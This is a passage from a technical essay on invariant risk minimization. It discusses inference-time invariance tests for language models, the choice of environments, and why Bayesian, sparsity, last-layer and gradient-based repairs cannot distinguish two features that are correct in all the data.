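As a training objective, the essay's idea is the same as the original IRM constraint, so a perfect fit still satisfies it trivially. For language models, the essay proposes testing invariance at inference time, when the model answers questions. A low training loss does not guarantee success in this test, because a model that has memorised a sentence in one wording may give a different answer in another context. But a model can also be consistent in trivial ways, either by always declining to answer, much like the null predictor, or by answering "Berlin" in every context. The test would therefore need a separate measure of whether the answers are correct.

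The choice of environments also matters, because comparing them will not reveal an error they all share. The essay quotes the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for selecting them.

### Features that are right in all the data

Lopez-Paz gives the example of a model that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers. There are only 64 pairs, so a lookup table can match the carrying rule on all of them. The table and the rule differ only on longer numbers, so neither dividing the pairs into environments nor testing the model on more three-digit questions can distinguish them.

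Shape and colour stand in the same relation in version B of the earlier example, where both are right in every picture, held-out pictures included. If both features take the value $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, exchanging them changes no number that any of the repairs computes:

- In Bayesian IRM, the posterior is the same for a classifier on shape as for one on colour, so the penalties are equal.
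- A sparsity limit of one feature forces a choice, but both choices have the same loss. The theorem of Du and Banerjee excludes this case, because it requires the noise in the spurious features to differ between environments.
- A new last layer has zero loss on held-out data with either feature.
- Every penalty based on gradients is the same for both.

In a real network, a prior or a sparsity limit might still favour the feature that is stronger or easier to learn, which may well be the colour.
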